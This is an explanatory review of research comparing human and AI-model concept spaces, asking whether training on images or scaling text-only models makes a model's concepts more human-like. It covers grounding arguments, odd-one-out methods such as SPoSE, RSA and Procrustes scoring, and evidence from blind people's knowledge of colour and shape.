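# Image training versus text-only scale: which gives AI models more human-like concepts

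## Concepts, grounding and the two training routes

A concept, as psychologists use the word, is what a person has stored about a kind of thing. Someone with the concept "lemon" knows that a lemon is a citrus fruit, yellow when ripe, roughly egg-shaped, sour, waxy to the touch, and good for squeezing over fish. They learned some of this from what other people said or wrote, and the rest from seeing, handling and tasting lemons. An AI language model trained on text alone can produce the same list, which raises the question of how closely its concepts resemble human ones and what would bring them closer. The two main routes are to train a model on images as well as text, or to make a text-only model larger.

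Researchers compare a person's concepts with a model's by looking at how each arranges many concepts relative to one another. Most people would put a lemon close to a lime, some way from a tennis ball and a long way from a hammer. In such an arrangement, called a concept space, the distance between two concepts, or a score computed from their coordinates, represents how similar they are.

"Human-like" can then mean several things. A model may find the same things similar as people do, such as lemon and lime. Representational similarity analysis tests for this by correlating the model's table of pairwise similarities with the human one. A model may also have the same dimensions, meaning that properties such as "food-related" or "yellow" underlie its similarities as they do human ones. Methods such as SPoSE infer those properties from people's choices. Or it may give the same ratings as people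 when asked directly how strongly a lemon is experienced through taste. Success on one of these does not guarantee success on another. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* that pasta and roses might both rate highly for smell, yet people think pasta is more like noodles than roses, because looks and taste count too. A model could also place lemon near lime only because the two words appear in the same recipes, and not because both fruits are sour.

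### How the two kinds of model learn

A text-only model is a language model trained on text without images, sound or other sensory input. During training, it works through an enormous body of writing, assigning a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the text that actually follows and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct continuation more probable. Nobody supplies a definition of "lemon", but the word often appears near "juice", "zest" and "sour", and "hammer" does not, so the model has to represent the two words differently to predict well. These representations are lists of numbers, which researchers can treat as positions in a concept space. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, note that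 word prediction is also a central part of how people process language, although people learn from far less data and in a different format.

A vision-language model, which many papers call a "multimodal large language model", is trained on images as well as text. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) describes a common recipe, which is to take a network already trained on images and a language model already trained on text, and learn a mapping between them. Meta made its Llama 3.2 Vision models roughly this way, by adding a network for images to its text-only Llama 3.1 models and training the result on images and text together. A photograph of a lemon shows that it is yellow even if no one has written the word, but it conveys nothing directly about the lemon's sourness, weight or firmness.

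Scale means the number of parameters in a model and the amount of data it was trained on. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate that a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, while a large language model is trained on a thousand to a hundred thousand times as many.

Instruction tuning, which is further training after the main run that teaches a model to follow requests, also tends to vary along with images and scale. This matters because many tests of a model's concepts consist of requests, such as to rate a word or pick the odd one out. When Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) had models rate how concrete words are in *Grounded Concreteness*, they switched to the instruction-tuned versions to get reliable answers in a consistent format. A model may therefore score better on such a test only because it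 is better at following instructions.

### The dispute over grounding

Grounding is a link between a word and something other than words, such as images, sensations or actions. The argument that text cannot supply this link predates today's language models. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He starts from the premise that a symbol's shape is arbitrary, in that the word "lemon" does not resemble a lemon. A program that works only on shapes therefore cannot connect the symbol to the thing, and looking the symbol up only produces more symbols. He compares this to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, much as codebreakers do, but Harnad thought it impossible for someone with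 no first language. A footnote adds that the entire body of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. If he is right, training on more text cannot make up for a lack of grounding.

Harnad's own solution is to ground words in the senses. A learner first forms inner copies of what objects project onto the eye or the skin, which are enough to judge whether two horses look alike. The learner then picks out the features that distinguish horses from things that could be mistaken for them, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. After that, the learner can pick up new words from descriptions. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" by looking could recognise a zebra at first sight, having only heard that it is a horse with stripes.

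Not every word needs its own sensory experience. Harnad (2024) reports in *Language Writ Large* that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in an ordinary dictionary, though he warns that dictionaries for adults are a poor guide to how children learn. If anything similar held for models, training on images could improve even concepts that no photograph depicts. Harnad would be cautious about that conclusion. He holds that a text-only model has no grounding, because a definition can ground a new word only for someone whose other words are already grounded. But by grounding he means learning through action, as a castaway learns which mushrooms are edible by trying them, and captioned photographs offer at most a small part of that.

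Barsalou (1999) argues in *Perceptual symbol systems* that human concepts are made from perception itself. If this is true, it sets a harder target for AI models. When someone sees and tastes a lemon, attention selects parts of the experience, such as the yellow or the sourness, and memory stores them. Thinking of a lemon later partly reactivates the same sensory areas of the brain. Memories of the same component gather into what Barsalou calls a simulator, which can produce endless new versions of it. As evidence, he cites patients in whom damage to the visual system disrupts knowledge of categories that people know mainly by sight, such as birds.

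Barsalou contrasts this with "amodal" symbols, whose inner structure has no connection with perception. He says there is no reason for the amodal symbols for blue and green to be more alike than those for blue and red. He also rejects the idea that word representations computed from text could underlie human understanding, citing experiments by Glenberg and colleagues. His point about colour is a weaker objection to today's language models than to the systems he mostly had in mind, because a language model's representations of colour words depend on how people use those words and so are not arbitrary relative to one another. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a text-only model recovered much of the geometry of colour. A weaker version of Barsalou's case still holds and can be tested. If human concepts are built from perception, a model without senses should do worst on the parts of a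 concept that people learn by sensing.

The best-known argument aimed at language models themselves comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as anything observable about language, such as sounds, marks on a page or bytes. Meaning is then a relation between form and communicative intent, which is what a speaker is trying to get across. They write this relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) that each match an expression e with an intent i it can evoke. Intents concern something outside language, such as a window that somebody wants opened. A text-only model's training data contain the expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller argue that the model cannot learn the pairing from that data.

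Their thought experiment has two English speakers stranded on separate islands, exchanging messages by undersea cable, while a highly intelligent octopus taps the line. The octopus becomes good enough at predicting replies to pass for one of the speakers in small talk. But when a bear approaches and the other speaker asks for help building a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks. They say explicitly that the amount of form does not matter, so listening for longer would not help.

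They are more open to training on images if something connects the images to the text. They imagine a model trained on English text and a huge set of photographs, with nothing linking the two, and argue that it still could not answer a question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They allow that a model might learn meaning from text joined to other data that carry some of the speaker's intent. Captioned images at least connect the words to the picture.

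Bender and Koller also accept that the internal representations of language models capture similarity of meaning, which they consider "only a weak reflection of actual meaning". This limits what any comparison of concept spaces can settle, because even if a text-only model reproduced human similarity judgements perfectly, they could consistently deny that it had learned what words mean.

The main reply disputes their definition. Piantadosi and Hill argue that reference, the connection between a word and a thing, is not what gives most words their meaning. "Justice", for example, has no object to point at. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be a barcode, or be larger than a house, and people would still call it a stamp if someone paid for it and attached it to a letter to get the letter delivered. On this view, a concept's meaning lies mostly in its role among other concepts, and a model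 can learn such roles from text because people with those concepts wrote the text. They compare this with working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a result from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which shows that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one. They suggest that text is a similarly partial record of how people use their concepts.

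Other replies appeal directly to how text relates to the world. *Understanding AI* (2024) holds that languages and large bodies of text "somehow mirror the world". *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) grants that a model trained on random marks would learn no meaning, but points out that ordinary text is very different because people produced it while dealing with the world.

The word "somehow" leaves a good deal unexplained there. Piantadosi and Hill are more careful and claim only that some properties of meaning can be recovered from text. Xie and Alanwar suggest that text contains the relations between words but not their sensory content, which stays with the people who use them. They compare this to a person born blind, who learns from language what animals look like and agrees with sighted people on most points, but differs on colour.

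Language researchers disagree about whether a text-only model can understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of them accepted that it could in some non-trivial sense. It also cites Ellie Pavlick, who proposes studying the models' representations to see whether they have the structure that grounding should provide. That requires a human standard to compare them with.

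### The human data

Three collections supply much of that standard. THINGS is a set of 1,854 objects with 26,107 photographs, at least twelve of each object. Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) began with a list of about 40,000 English words, kept the concrete nouns, merged synonyms and dropped objects that people failed to name as expected from a picture. They also left out sounds ("music"), actions ("smack"), people in roles ("doctor") and drinks that nobody can identify without a label ("gin"). In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated broader properties of words, such as how exciting or calming a word is and how easily it brings an image to mind. For *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*, Lynott, Connell and colleagues (2019) collected ratings of 39,707 words and short phrases from 3,500 people. The raters judged from 0 to 5 how strongly they experience each one through six senses (the usual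 five plus sensations inside the body) and through actions of five parts of the body. *Sensorimotor distance* treats the eleven average ratings as coordinates, so the norms can be used directly as a concept space.

The choice of collection affects the result. A set of objects picked because people can recognise them in photographs favours a model trained on photographs. The Lancaster ratings include taste, smell and the use of the legs, about which images provide much less information.

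### Two questions to keep apart

Training on images could easily make a model's concepts more human-like without helping more than scale does. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that language models have come to match human data more closely as they have improved, and that models trained on images and text match human judgements better than models trained on text alone. Neither finding shows whether image training or scale helps more.

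Even the first question is not fully settled. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reviews attempts to add images to small language models trained on limited text and finds that most entries failed to beat the baselines. Training on captions sometimes made the models worse at language.

Xu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, trained on text, with GPT-4, trained on images too, but GPT-4 is a later model that differs in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of image training. Roy and colleagues came closer by comparing matched pairs, in which a text-only model and a vision-language model share the same underlying language model. They gave both kinds written questions without pictures. The text-only models answered 68.0% correctly at 8 billion parameters and 78.8% at 70 billion. The vision-language models built from them answered 77.5% and 85.5% correctly. On these figures, image training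 added 9.5 percentage points to the smaller model's score, while making the text-only model almost nine times larger added 10.8.

That is nearly a tie, but it measures correct answers rather than human-like concepts. The models are also imperfectly matched, because the vision-language models, at 11 and 90 billion parameters, are larger than their text-only partners and had additional training that may have taught them more than what things look like.

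## How a concept space is recovered from judgements and compared

Researchers can't observe a person's concept space directly, so they infer it from the person's choices. In the odd-one-out task, someone sees three objects, such as an apple, a banana and a fire engine, and picks the one least like the other two, which amounts to picking the most similar pair. Asking for similarity ratings would be more direct, but Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cat, Rat, Meow* that people use rating scales differently. The odd-one-out task avoids this problem because it doesn't use a scale.

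The other objects in the triplet affect which properties matter. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tomato, a lipstick and a rock. Someone might pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both. Putting each object in many different triplets shows which of its properties people use.

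The 1,854 THINGS objects form about 1.06 billion triplets, far too many to ask people about. Zheng and colleagues collected 1.45 million choices, a little over 0.1% of the total, from online workers who saw photographs without labels. They introduced SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding) to predict the rest.

### From choices to dimensions

SPoSE gives every object a list of weights, one for each dimension. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists: multiply their weights on each dimension, then add up the results. For objects i, j and k, the probability that people pick k as the odd one out is

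P(k is odd) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

where xᵢ is the list of weights for object i, and exp is the exponential function, which turns every similarity into a positive number. The more alike i and j are compared with the other two pairs, the more likely people are to leave out k. The rule gives probabilities because people disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier answers.

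Suppose there are only three dimensions, "food", "red" and "vehicle", and that the apple has weights (1, 1, 0), the banana (1, 0, 0) and the fire engine (0, 1.2, 1.5). The table shows the rule's predictions with and without the "red" dimension.

| Odd one out | Remaining pair | Similarity of pair | Probability | Similarity without "red" | Probability without "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Apple, fire engine | 1.2 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.21 |
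| Fire engine | Apple, banana | 1 | 0.39 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Apple | Banana, fire engine | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.21 |

With colour included, the banana is the most likely odd one out, because the apple and the fire engine are both red. Without colour, the fire engine is the most likely choice. Its large "vehicle" weight makes no difference, since neither of the other objects is a vehicle. An AI model that represented food and vehicles fully but not colour would therefore differ from people on this triplet, while agreeing with them on the many triplets where colour is irrelevant.

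E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, apply the same deletion to real choices. They remove each dimension in turn, recalculate the probability, and treat the dimension whose removal changes it most as the main reason for the choice. They acknowledge that this oversimplifies choices that depend on several dimensions together.

SPoSE is not given labels such as "red" or "food". Zheng and colleagues started with random weights on 90 unnamed dimensions, and the fitting procedure repeatedly adjusted them to make people's choices more probable. It also applied a penalty proportional to the sum of all the weights, so a weight stayed above zero only if it improved the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The resulting weights were sparse, with the median object having a non-zero weight on only 14 of the 49 remaining dimensions. People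 can then name a dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it.

The weights also cannot be negative, so researchers can read each one as how much of a property an object has. If negative weights were allowed, a lemon and a hammer could count as more alike because both had a negative weight on "animal". The two constraints also help to determine the directions of the axes. Without them, rotating all the axes together would leave every dot product unchanged, so no single axis would have a particular meaning.

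The judgements do not completely determine the dimensions. When Zheng and colleagues refitted SPoSE eleven times from different random starting points, they got between 47 and 50 dimensions, about 39 of which closely matched between any two runs. More data can also change the dimensions. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) extended the collection to 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people and recovered 66 dimensions. Some were finer versions of earlier ones, such as "dessert" rather than "food". A claim that a model lacks some human dimension is therefore stronger if that dimension reappears whenever researchers refit the human data.

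Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) developed VICE (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings) to make the dimensions more stable. They argue that SPoSE's penalty can shrink the large weights that matter most, and that its cut-off for discarding weak dimensions is arbitrary. VICE estimates an average value and an uncertainty for each weight, starting from the assumption that the weight either lies very close to zero or comes from a much wider range. This assumption separates whether a property applies to an object from how strongly it applies. VICE then drops any dimension on which five or fewer objects have a weight that is confidently above zero. It predicted people's choices at least as well as SPoSE, and its dimensions were more reproducible.

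Both methods can find only properties that affect choices among the objects tested. People may know that lemons feel waxy, for example, but never use this to choose between photographs. Researchers can also apply SPoSE to a model's choices, with the same limit. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises a study in which Du and colleagues did this for a text-only model and a vision-language model, recovering 66 dimensions for each.

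### Ordinal embedding from anchored choices

Another version of the task fixes one object as an anchor and asks which of two others is more like it. If someone answers that a lion is more like a bear than a banjo, the lion should be closer to the bear than to the banjo in the concept space. Ordinal embedding moves the objects until the distances between them fit as many of these answers as possible.

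People answer inconsistently, so the method assigns a probability to each possible answer. In one common rule, which Zheng and colleagues describe, the probability of choosing j over k as more similar to anchor i is (μ + dᵢₖ²) / (2μ + dᵢⱼ² + dᵢₖ²), where d is the distance between two objects and μ is a constant. If the bear and the banjo are equally far from the lion, the probability of choosing the bear is one half. If the bear is at distance 1, the banjo is at distance 3 and μ is 1, that probability is 10/12, or 0.83.

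The number of answers needed to recover a concept space grows roughly as n × d × log₂(n) for n objects in d dimensions. For 128 objects in 30 dimensions, that is about 26,900 answers, out of more than a million possible anchored questions. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (2025), Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues collected 35,000 answers from each of the 77 models they compared.

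Ordinal embedding recovers distances but not meaningful dimensions, because rotating the whole space doesn't change any distance. It can show that apples lie near fire engines, but not that colour is the reason. The distances hardly depend on the method, though. When Studdiford and colleagues applied SPoSE and ordinal embedding to human choices about the same concepts, the resulting spaces matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.99).

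### Scoring the match between two spaces

A human space and a model's space may have different numbers of dimensions, and no given way to match the dimensions of one to those of the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by correlating only the two tables of pairwise similarities. For the three pairs formed by the apple, banana and fire engine, the similarities are 1.2, 1 and 0 with the full set of dimensions, and 0, 1 and 0 without colour. The correlation between the two sets is 0.36. With all the THINGS objects, each table would cover about 1.7 million pairs.

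Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend correlating ranks rather than raw values. This tests whether the pairs have the same order of similarity in both spaces, without assuming that equal differences in similarity in one space correspond to equal differences in the other.

A single correlation does not reveal which properties the two spaces share, and strong features can hide weaker ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that two networks computing a difficult function were less similar to each other under RSA than either was to a network computing only simple functions. In a simulation in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), shared variation that was irrelevant to the task dominated the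 RSA score. A low score can also mislead, because two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have quite different tables of similarities, as *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) proves for a simple class of networks.

Procrustes analysis compares the positions of the objects instead. It is like having two maps of the same towns on transparent sheets, and sliding, turning and resizing one until its towns lie as close as possible to their counterparts on the other. The score depends on the gaps that remain:

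R² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps between matching points) / (sum of squared distances of the human points from their centre)

A perfect match scores 1, and a score of 0 means the model's map does no better than placing every object at the centre of the human map. The method can rotate the map freely, so a high score does not show that the model has the same separate dimensions as people. Squaring gives the most weight to large distances, so a model can score well by separating animals from tools even if it arranges the animals badly.

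RSA and Procrustes R² often give the same ranking. Across the models that Studdiford and colleagues tested, the two scores correlated at 0.97.

### The noise ceiling

If 15 of 25 people pick the banana from a triplet, no predictor can agree with more than 60% of them. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy any predictor could reach, calculated by averaging the share of people who give the most popular answer over many triplets. Zheng and colleagues put it at 67.3%, using 614 triplets that were each judged by at least 20 people. SPoSE reached 63.7%, about nine-tenths of the way from guessing (33.3%) to the ceiling. The best of the older text-based word representations they tried on the full test scored 49.3%.

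This ceiling treats differences between people as noise. Hebart and colleagues found a ceiling of 68.7% when comparing different people and 86.3% when the same person saw a triplet again. The second figure is probably too high, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and some people may have remembered their answer. Even so, much of the apparent noise may come from stable differences in preference, such as some people paying more attention to colour. A model that reaches the usual ceiling has matched the majority's choices but does not necessarily have the concept space of any one person.

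Accuracy also doesn't measure how close a decision was. Linhardt and colleagues found that language models could match the majority about as often as the average person did, but the strength of a model's preference was only weakly related to how much people agreed.

### Asking a model or reading its activations

Researchers can ask a model the odd-one-out question, as they would a person. They can also use its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each object. They calculate how similar the activations are for each pair of objects, and treat the object outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) does this with photographs, and *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) does it with words in the text-only model LLaMA3-70B.

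The two methods can give very different results, especially for small models. Linhardt and colleagues tested 32 language models on 2,539 anchored choices between words and measured how often each model agreed with the human majority, where guessing would score 0.50. The instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5 models show this pattern.

| Parameters | Agreement when reading activations | Agreement when asking |
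|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 3 billion | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 7 billion | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Scale appears to make concepts much more human-like when the models are asked for judgements, but appears to make no difference when their activations are read directly. Answers in the wrong format explain little of this gap, since they made up at most 7% for these four models. The smallest model seems to represent the similarities but be unable to use them when answering. However, the activation scores are somewhat inflated because each comes from the layer that agreed best with people.

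Instruction tuning also changed the activations, raising the smallest Qwen model's score from 0.66 to 0.80. Tuned models may therefore give better answers partly because their activations changed, and not only because they follow the instructions better.

The wording of the prompt affects results even for models that can follow it. E and colleagues gave odd-one-out questions to three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. The 8-billion-parameter version agreed with people 40.5% of the time when it answered immediately and 52.3% when it reasoned first. The largest version, with 30 billion parameters, agreed with people least of the three when answering immediately (37.1%) and most when reasoning first (55.4%). A comparison of model sizes could therefore favour either the largest model or the smaller ones, depending on the prompt.

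Recovering a concept space from activations requires choosing which layer to read and what text to present each word in. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) covers eight instruction-tuned language models and 5,000 nouns. The researchers built one similarity table from each model's choices of the two most related words out of 16, and another from the words it produced in free association. On average, the first table correlated with one from the same model's activations at 0.43, and the second at 0.18. A table averaged from the other seven models' activations correlated with the model's own activation table at 0.74. The layer that best matched a model's choices was about 30% of the way through the network when the researchers used a single prompt for each word, and 72% when they averaged the word's activations over 50 ordinary sentences.

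Studdiford and colleagues chose to ask models for judgements rather than read their internal representations, partly because there is no general rule for which part of a model to read, and partly because people and models can then take the same test. This is reasonable, but a model's score then depends partly on how well it follows instructions. Where researchers can use both methods, agreement between them is better evidence than either result alone.

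### Pictures, words and instructions

People made their THINGS choices from photographs, while a text-only model needs words, and this difference affects the concepts themselves. The human dimensions rest on one photograph of each object. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* points out that a red apple may therefore have stood in for green ones too. Someone looking at that photograph can see the colour, while a model given only the word "apple" has to rely on what apples are usually like.

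A vision-language model can take photographs or words as input. If it gets photographs while a text-only model gets words, any advantage might come from having the photographs during the test rather than from having learned different concepts during training. Giving both models words isolates the effect of training better, but the human judgements may still depend on details that only the photographs show. Linhardt and colleagues avoided this problem by using a dataset in which people had judged words as well.

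The question also doesn't specify what kind of similarity counts. Most people in that dataset judged "cat" to be closer to "meow" than to "rat", while every model without instruction tuning favoured "rat". A cat and a rat are both animals, whereas a meow is a sound, so the models could have a sensible concept of a cat but use a different standard of similarity. Researchers can specify the standard instead. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, separate groups judged the same 190 objects by appearance, by attributes such as function, or by where one would find them.

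### Whether the structure survives a change of task

If a concept space describes what someone knows, and not just how they handle one test, different tasks should recover much the same space. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, using 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They compared the spaces recovered from features that Dutch speakers in Belgium had listed for each item, anchored choices by American online workers, and Americans' similarity ratings of every pair. The spaces were similar despite the differences in task, language and country. The squared Procrustes correlation, which measures how much of the variation in one space the other accounts for, was 0.96 between features and choices, 0.84 between features and ratings, and 0.72 between choices and ratings.

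GPT-3, given the same tasks as people, produced concept spaces that were less consistent from task to task than theirs. Its spaces resembled the human ones from the corresponding task fairly well for features (0.89) and choices (0.80), and less well for ratings (0.51). Its ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in its own features or choices. Its best match between tasks, 0.72 for features and choices, only equalled the worst human match. Google's FLAN models, which did the choice and rating tasks, were also less consistent than people.

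Suresh and colleagues suggest that people draw on the same stable core of knowledge in every task, while a language model works out a word's meaning each time from the surrounding text, including the instructions. GPT-3 may also have just been bad at using a seven-point scale, since its ratings were the main outlier. Its score of 0.80 for choices should be read with caution too, because separating the tools from the reptiles was apparently enough for a high score, even though the arrangement within each group looked very different from the human one.

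These models are now several generations old, and 30 concepts from two groups are a narrow test, so the finding is mostly of historical interest. Suresh and colleagues suggest that language models may have been less consistent because they lacked the visual, tactile and auditory knowledge that helps people organise concepts. They included one system trained with images, the text-processing half of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Its concept space was less human-like than the one from GPT-3's features, but CLIP differs from GPT-3 in so many other ways that the comparison provides little evidence about image training itself.

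## How text alone carries information about the perceived world

People mostly write about things they have seen, heard, handled or done, so the words they use together tend to reflect what occurs together in the world. In an example from *Words and Worlds Both*, "apple" often appears near "sweet". It may seldom appear near "peach", but both words appear near "sweet", "juicy" and "round", so a system that learns to predict words from their neighbours will represent the two similarly. According to what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Griffin, Wahab and Newell (2013), in *Distributional Learning of Appearance*, proposed a version for appearance alone, in which words for things that look alike tend to occur in similar contexts.

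Text can carry information about an object's appearance without describing it. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* points out that "whale" and "dolphin" both tend to occur near "ocean" and "sea" and rarely near "balcony". These nearby words indicate where the animals live, and animals that live in the sea tend to have fins and smooth, tapering bodies. A model that groups animals by habitat therefore also groups them partly by shape.

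### Reading size from word vectors

Early tests of this idea used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, computed from the words that appear near it in billions of words of text. The distance between two vectors measures only their overall similarity, whereas people can compare two things in different respects. For example, dolphins and alligators are similar in size, but alligators are much more dangerous.

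Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, found a simple way to recover such comparisons. They drew a line from "small" to "large" by subtracting one vector from the other, and calculated how far along it each animal falls:

size score of horse = horse · (large − small)

The dot is the dot product, which SPoSE also uses. Suppose "large − small" is (2, 0) and "dangerous − safe" is (0, 2), using invented two-number vectors. If the dolphin is at (3, 1) and the alligator at (3, 4), both score 6 for size, but the dolphin scores 2 for danger and the alligator 8. For the real size scale, Grand and colleagues used three words at each end, with "large", "big" and "huge" at one, and averaged the nine differences between the two sets.

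Grand and colleagues compared the scores with people's ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals by size or cities by cost. The median correlation was 0.47, but the correlations varied widely. The correlation was 0.94 for first names by gender, −0.15 for cities by cost and −0.12 for professions by whether people do them indoors or outdoors. Raters were highly consistent on most of the scales, so disagreement among them explains little of this variation. When they used only one end of the line, such as "large", instead of both, the median correlation fell to 0.06. A likely reason is that "large" and "small" occur in many of the same contexts, and subtracting one from the other removes what they share.

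### Concepts from definitions

A more basic weakness of static vectors is that "bat" gets the same numbers whether it means the animal or the thing used to hit a ball. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* describes a way to avoid this using LLaMA3-70B, a text-only model without instruction tuning. The researchers gave it a series of definitions, each followed by an arrow and the word defined, and then a new definition followed only by an arrow. They used the model's activations at that last arrow, just before it produced a word, as its representation of the concept.

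Given 24 examples, the model produced the right word from a definition for 89.5% of the THINGS objects tested. Shuffling all the words in the definitions lowered this only to 77.5%, so much of the information lies in which words a definition contains and less in their order. Across the 67 models studied, those with more parameters were generally more accurate, with a correlation of 0.92.

The researchers then compared the representations with two sets of human similarity judgements. One was SimLex-999, in which people rated 999 word pairs for similarity rather than association. Coffee and a cup, for instance, are strongly associated but not very similar. The other was a set of odd-one-out choices from THINGS.

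| Representation | Correlation with SimLex-999 ratings | Accuracy on THINGS choices |
|---|---|---|
| FastText (static word vectors) | 0.46 | 43.5% |
| DeConf (static vectors for each sense of a word) | 0.51 | 49.7% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.78 | 52.4% |
| Noise ceiling | not given | 67.7% |

The large gain on SimLex-999 comes from separating similarity from association. On another set of word pairs, which people had rated for relatedness, FastText did as well as LLaMA3-70B (both about 0.75). The older FastText vectors already captured which things go together, but they were much worse at distinguishing things that resemble coffee from things that accompany it.

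On the THINGS choices, LLaMA3-70B scored 56% of the way from chance to the noise ceiling, and DeConf scored 48%. The lead is small given how much larger LLaMA3-70B is, although DeConf gets some help from WordNet, a hand-compiled database of word senses. LLaMA3-70B also had help, because it was given a definition of every object, and definitions can mention appearance. The researchers' example definition describes the moon as round and glowing.

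The researchers identified which human dimension had decided each choice. The seven dimensions on which the model failed most often were all colours, followed by textures and shapes. Dimensions such as "animal-related" and "food-related" were much easier to predict from its activations. Some of the colour errors must come from the test itself, since people saw photographs and the model did not.

The same model did far better than static vectors on the 52 scales from Grand and colleagues, with a median correlation of 0.82. The comparison slightly favors the model, because the researchers gave it the two extremes of each scale, such as the largest and smallest animal, while Grand and colleagues supplied only adjectives. Excluding the extremes from the scoring lowered the median only to 0.80, but the model had still seen them. Even so, a text-only model clearly learned a good deal about size,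 speed and danger without separate training on them.

### What people blind from birth know

People blind from birth can be compared with text-only models, especially on colour, which people perceive only through sight. They are still much better grounded than the models, because they have touched, heard and smelled many of the things they read and talk about.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The two groups' similarity tables correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people made piles of white, pink or black-and-white animals, but the blind group made no similar piles.

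Colour was also the easiest of the three to put into words. Sighted people labelled their colour piles briefly and consistently ("white", "gray"), while their labels for shape piles were long and varied from person to person. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they would have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer appearance from the kind of animal, for example that an ostrich has feathers because it is a bird. The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most blind people chose the giraffe and most sighted people the parrot. Colour is harder to infer from an animal's kind, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

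Word statistics might supply some of this knowledge without any reasoning about kinds. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, showed that static word vectors partly reproduced how blind and sighted people sorted the animals, though the vectors contained much less information about colour than about shape. The animals' kinds could also be recovered from the vectors, which matters because blind people must somehow learn that an ostrich is a bird. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Reply to Lewis et al*, answered that blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than with the vectors on every property, and that the vectors led to errors no person makes, such as implying that goldfish have feathers.

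I find it hard to see a deep conflict here for current language models.

A model could learn from context which animals are birds, then apply what it has learned about birds to all of them. Kim and colleagues suggest that models would learn appearance better by making such inferences.

Blind people know a lot about how colours relate to one another. *Consensus Paper* cites findings that blind people judge red to be closer to orange than to green. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that they also share sighted people's intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly. At least some of this knowledge could plausibly come from text. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, used projection to show that word vectors contain associations such as red with hot and blue with cold.

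However, people can know an object's colour without using it to organise their concepts. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. A text-only model might likewise answer "yellow" when asked what colour lemons are, yet give colour too little weight in its concept space. Training on images could then make the model's concepts more human-like without teaching it any new facts about lemons.

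### Where text should fall short

People often leave out the most obvious properties of things. Hardly anyone writes "round ball", because the reader already knows that balls are round. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, measured this for the 30 animals that Kim and colleagues had used, in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. When speakers gave an animal a colour, it was the typical one only 25% of the time. For 23 of the animals, the colour they mentioned most often was untypical, as in "white elephant". The descriptions blind people hear would therefore often mislead them about colour, which weakens the argument that they cannot be learning from descriptions.

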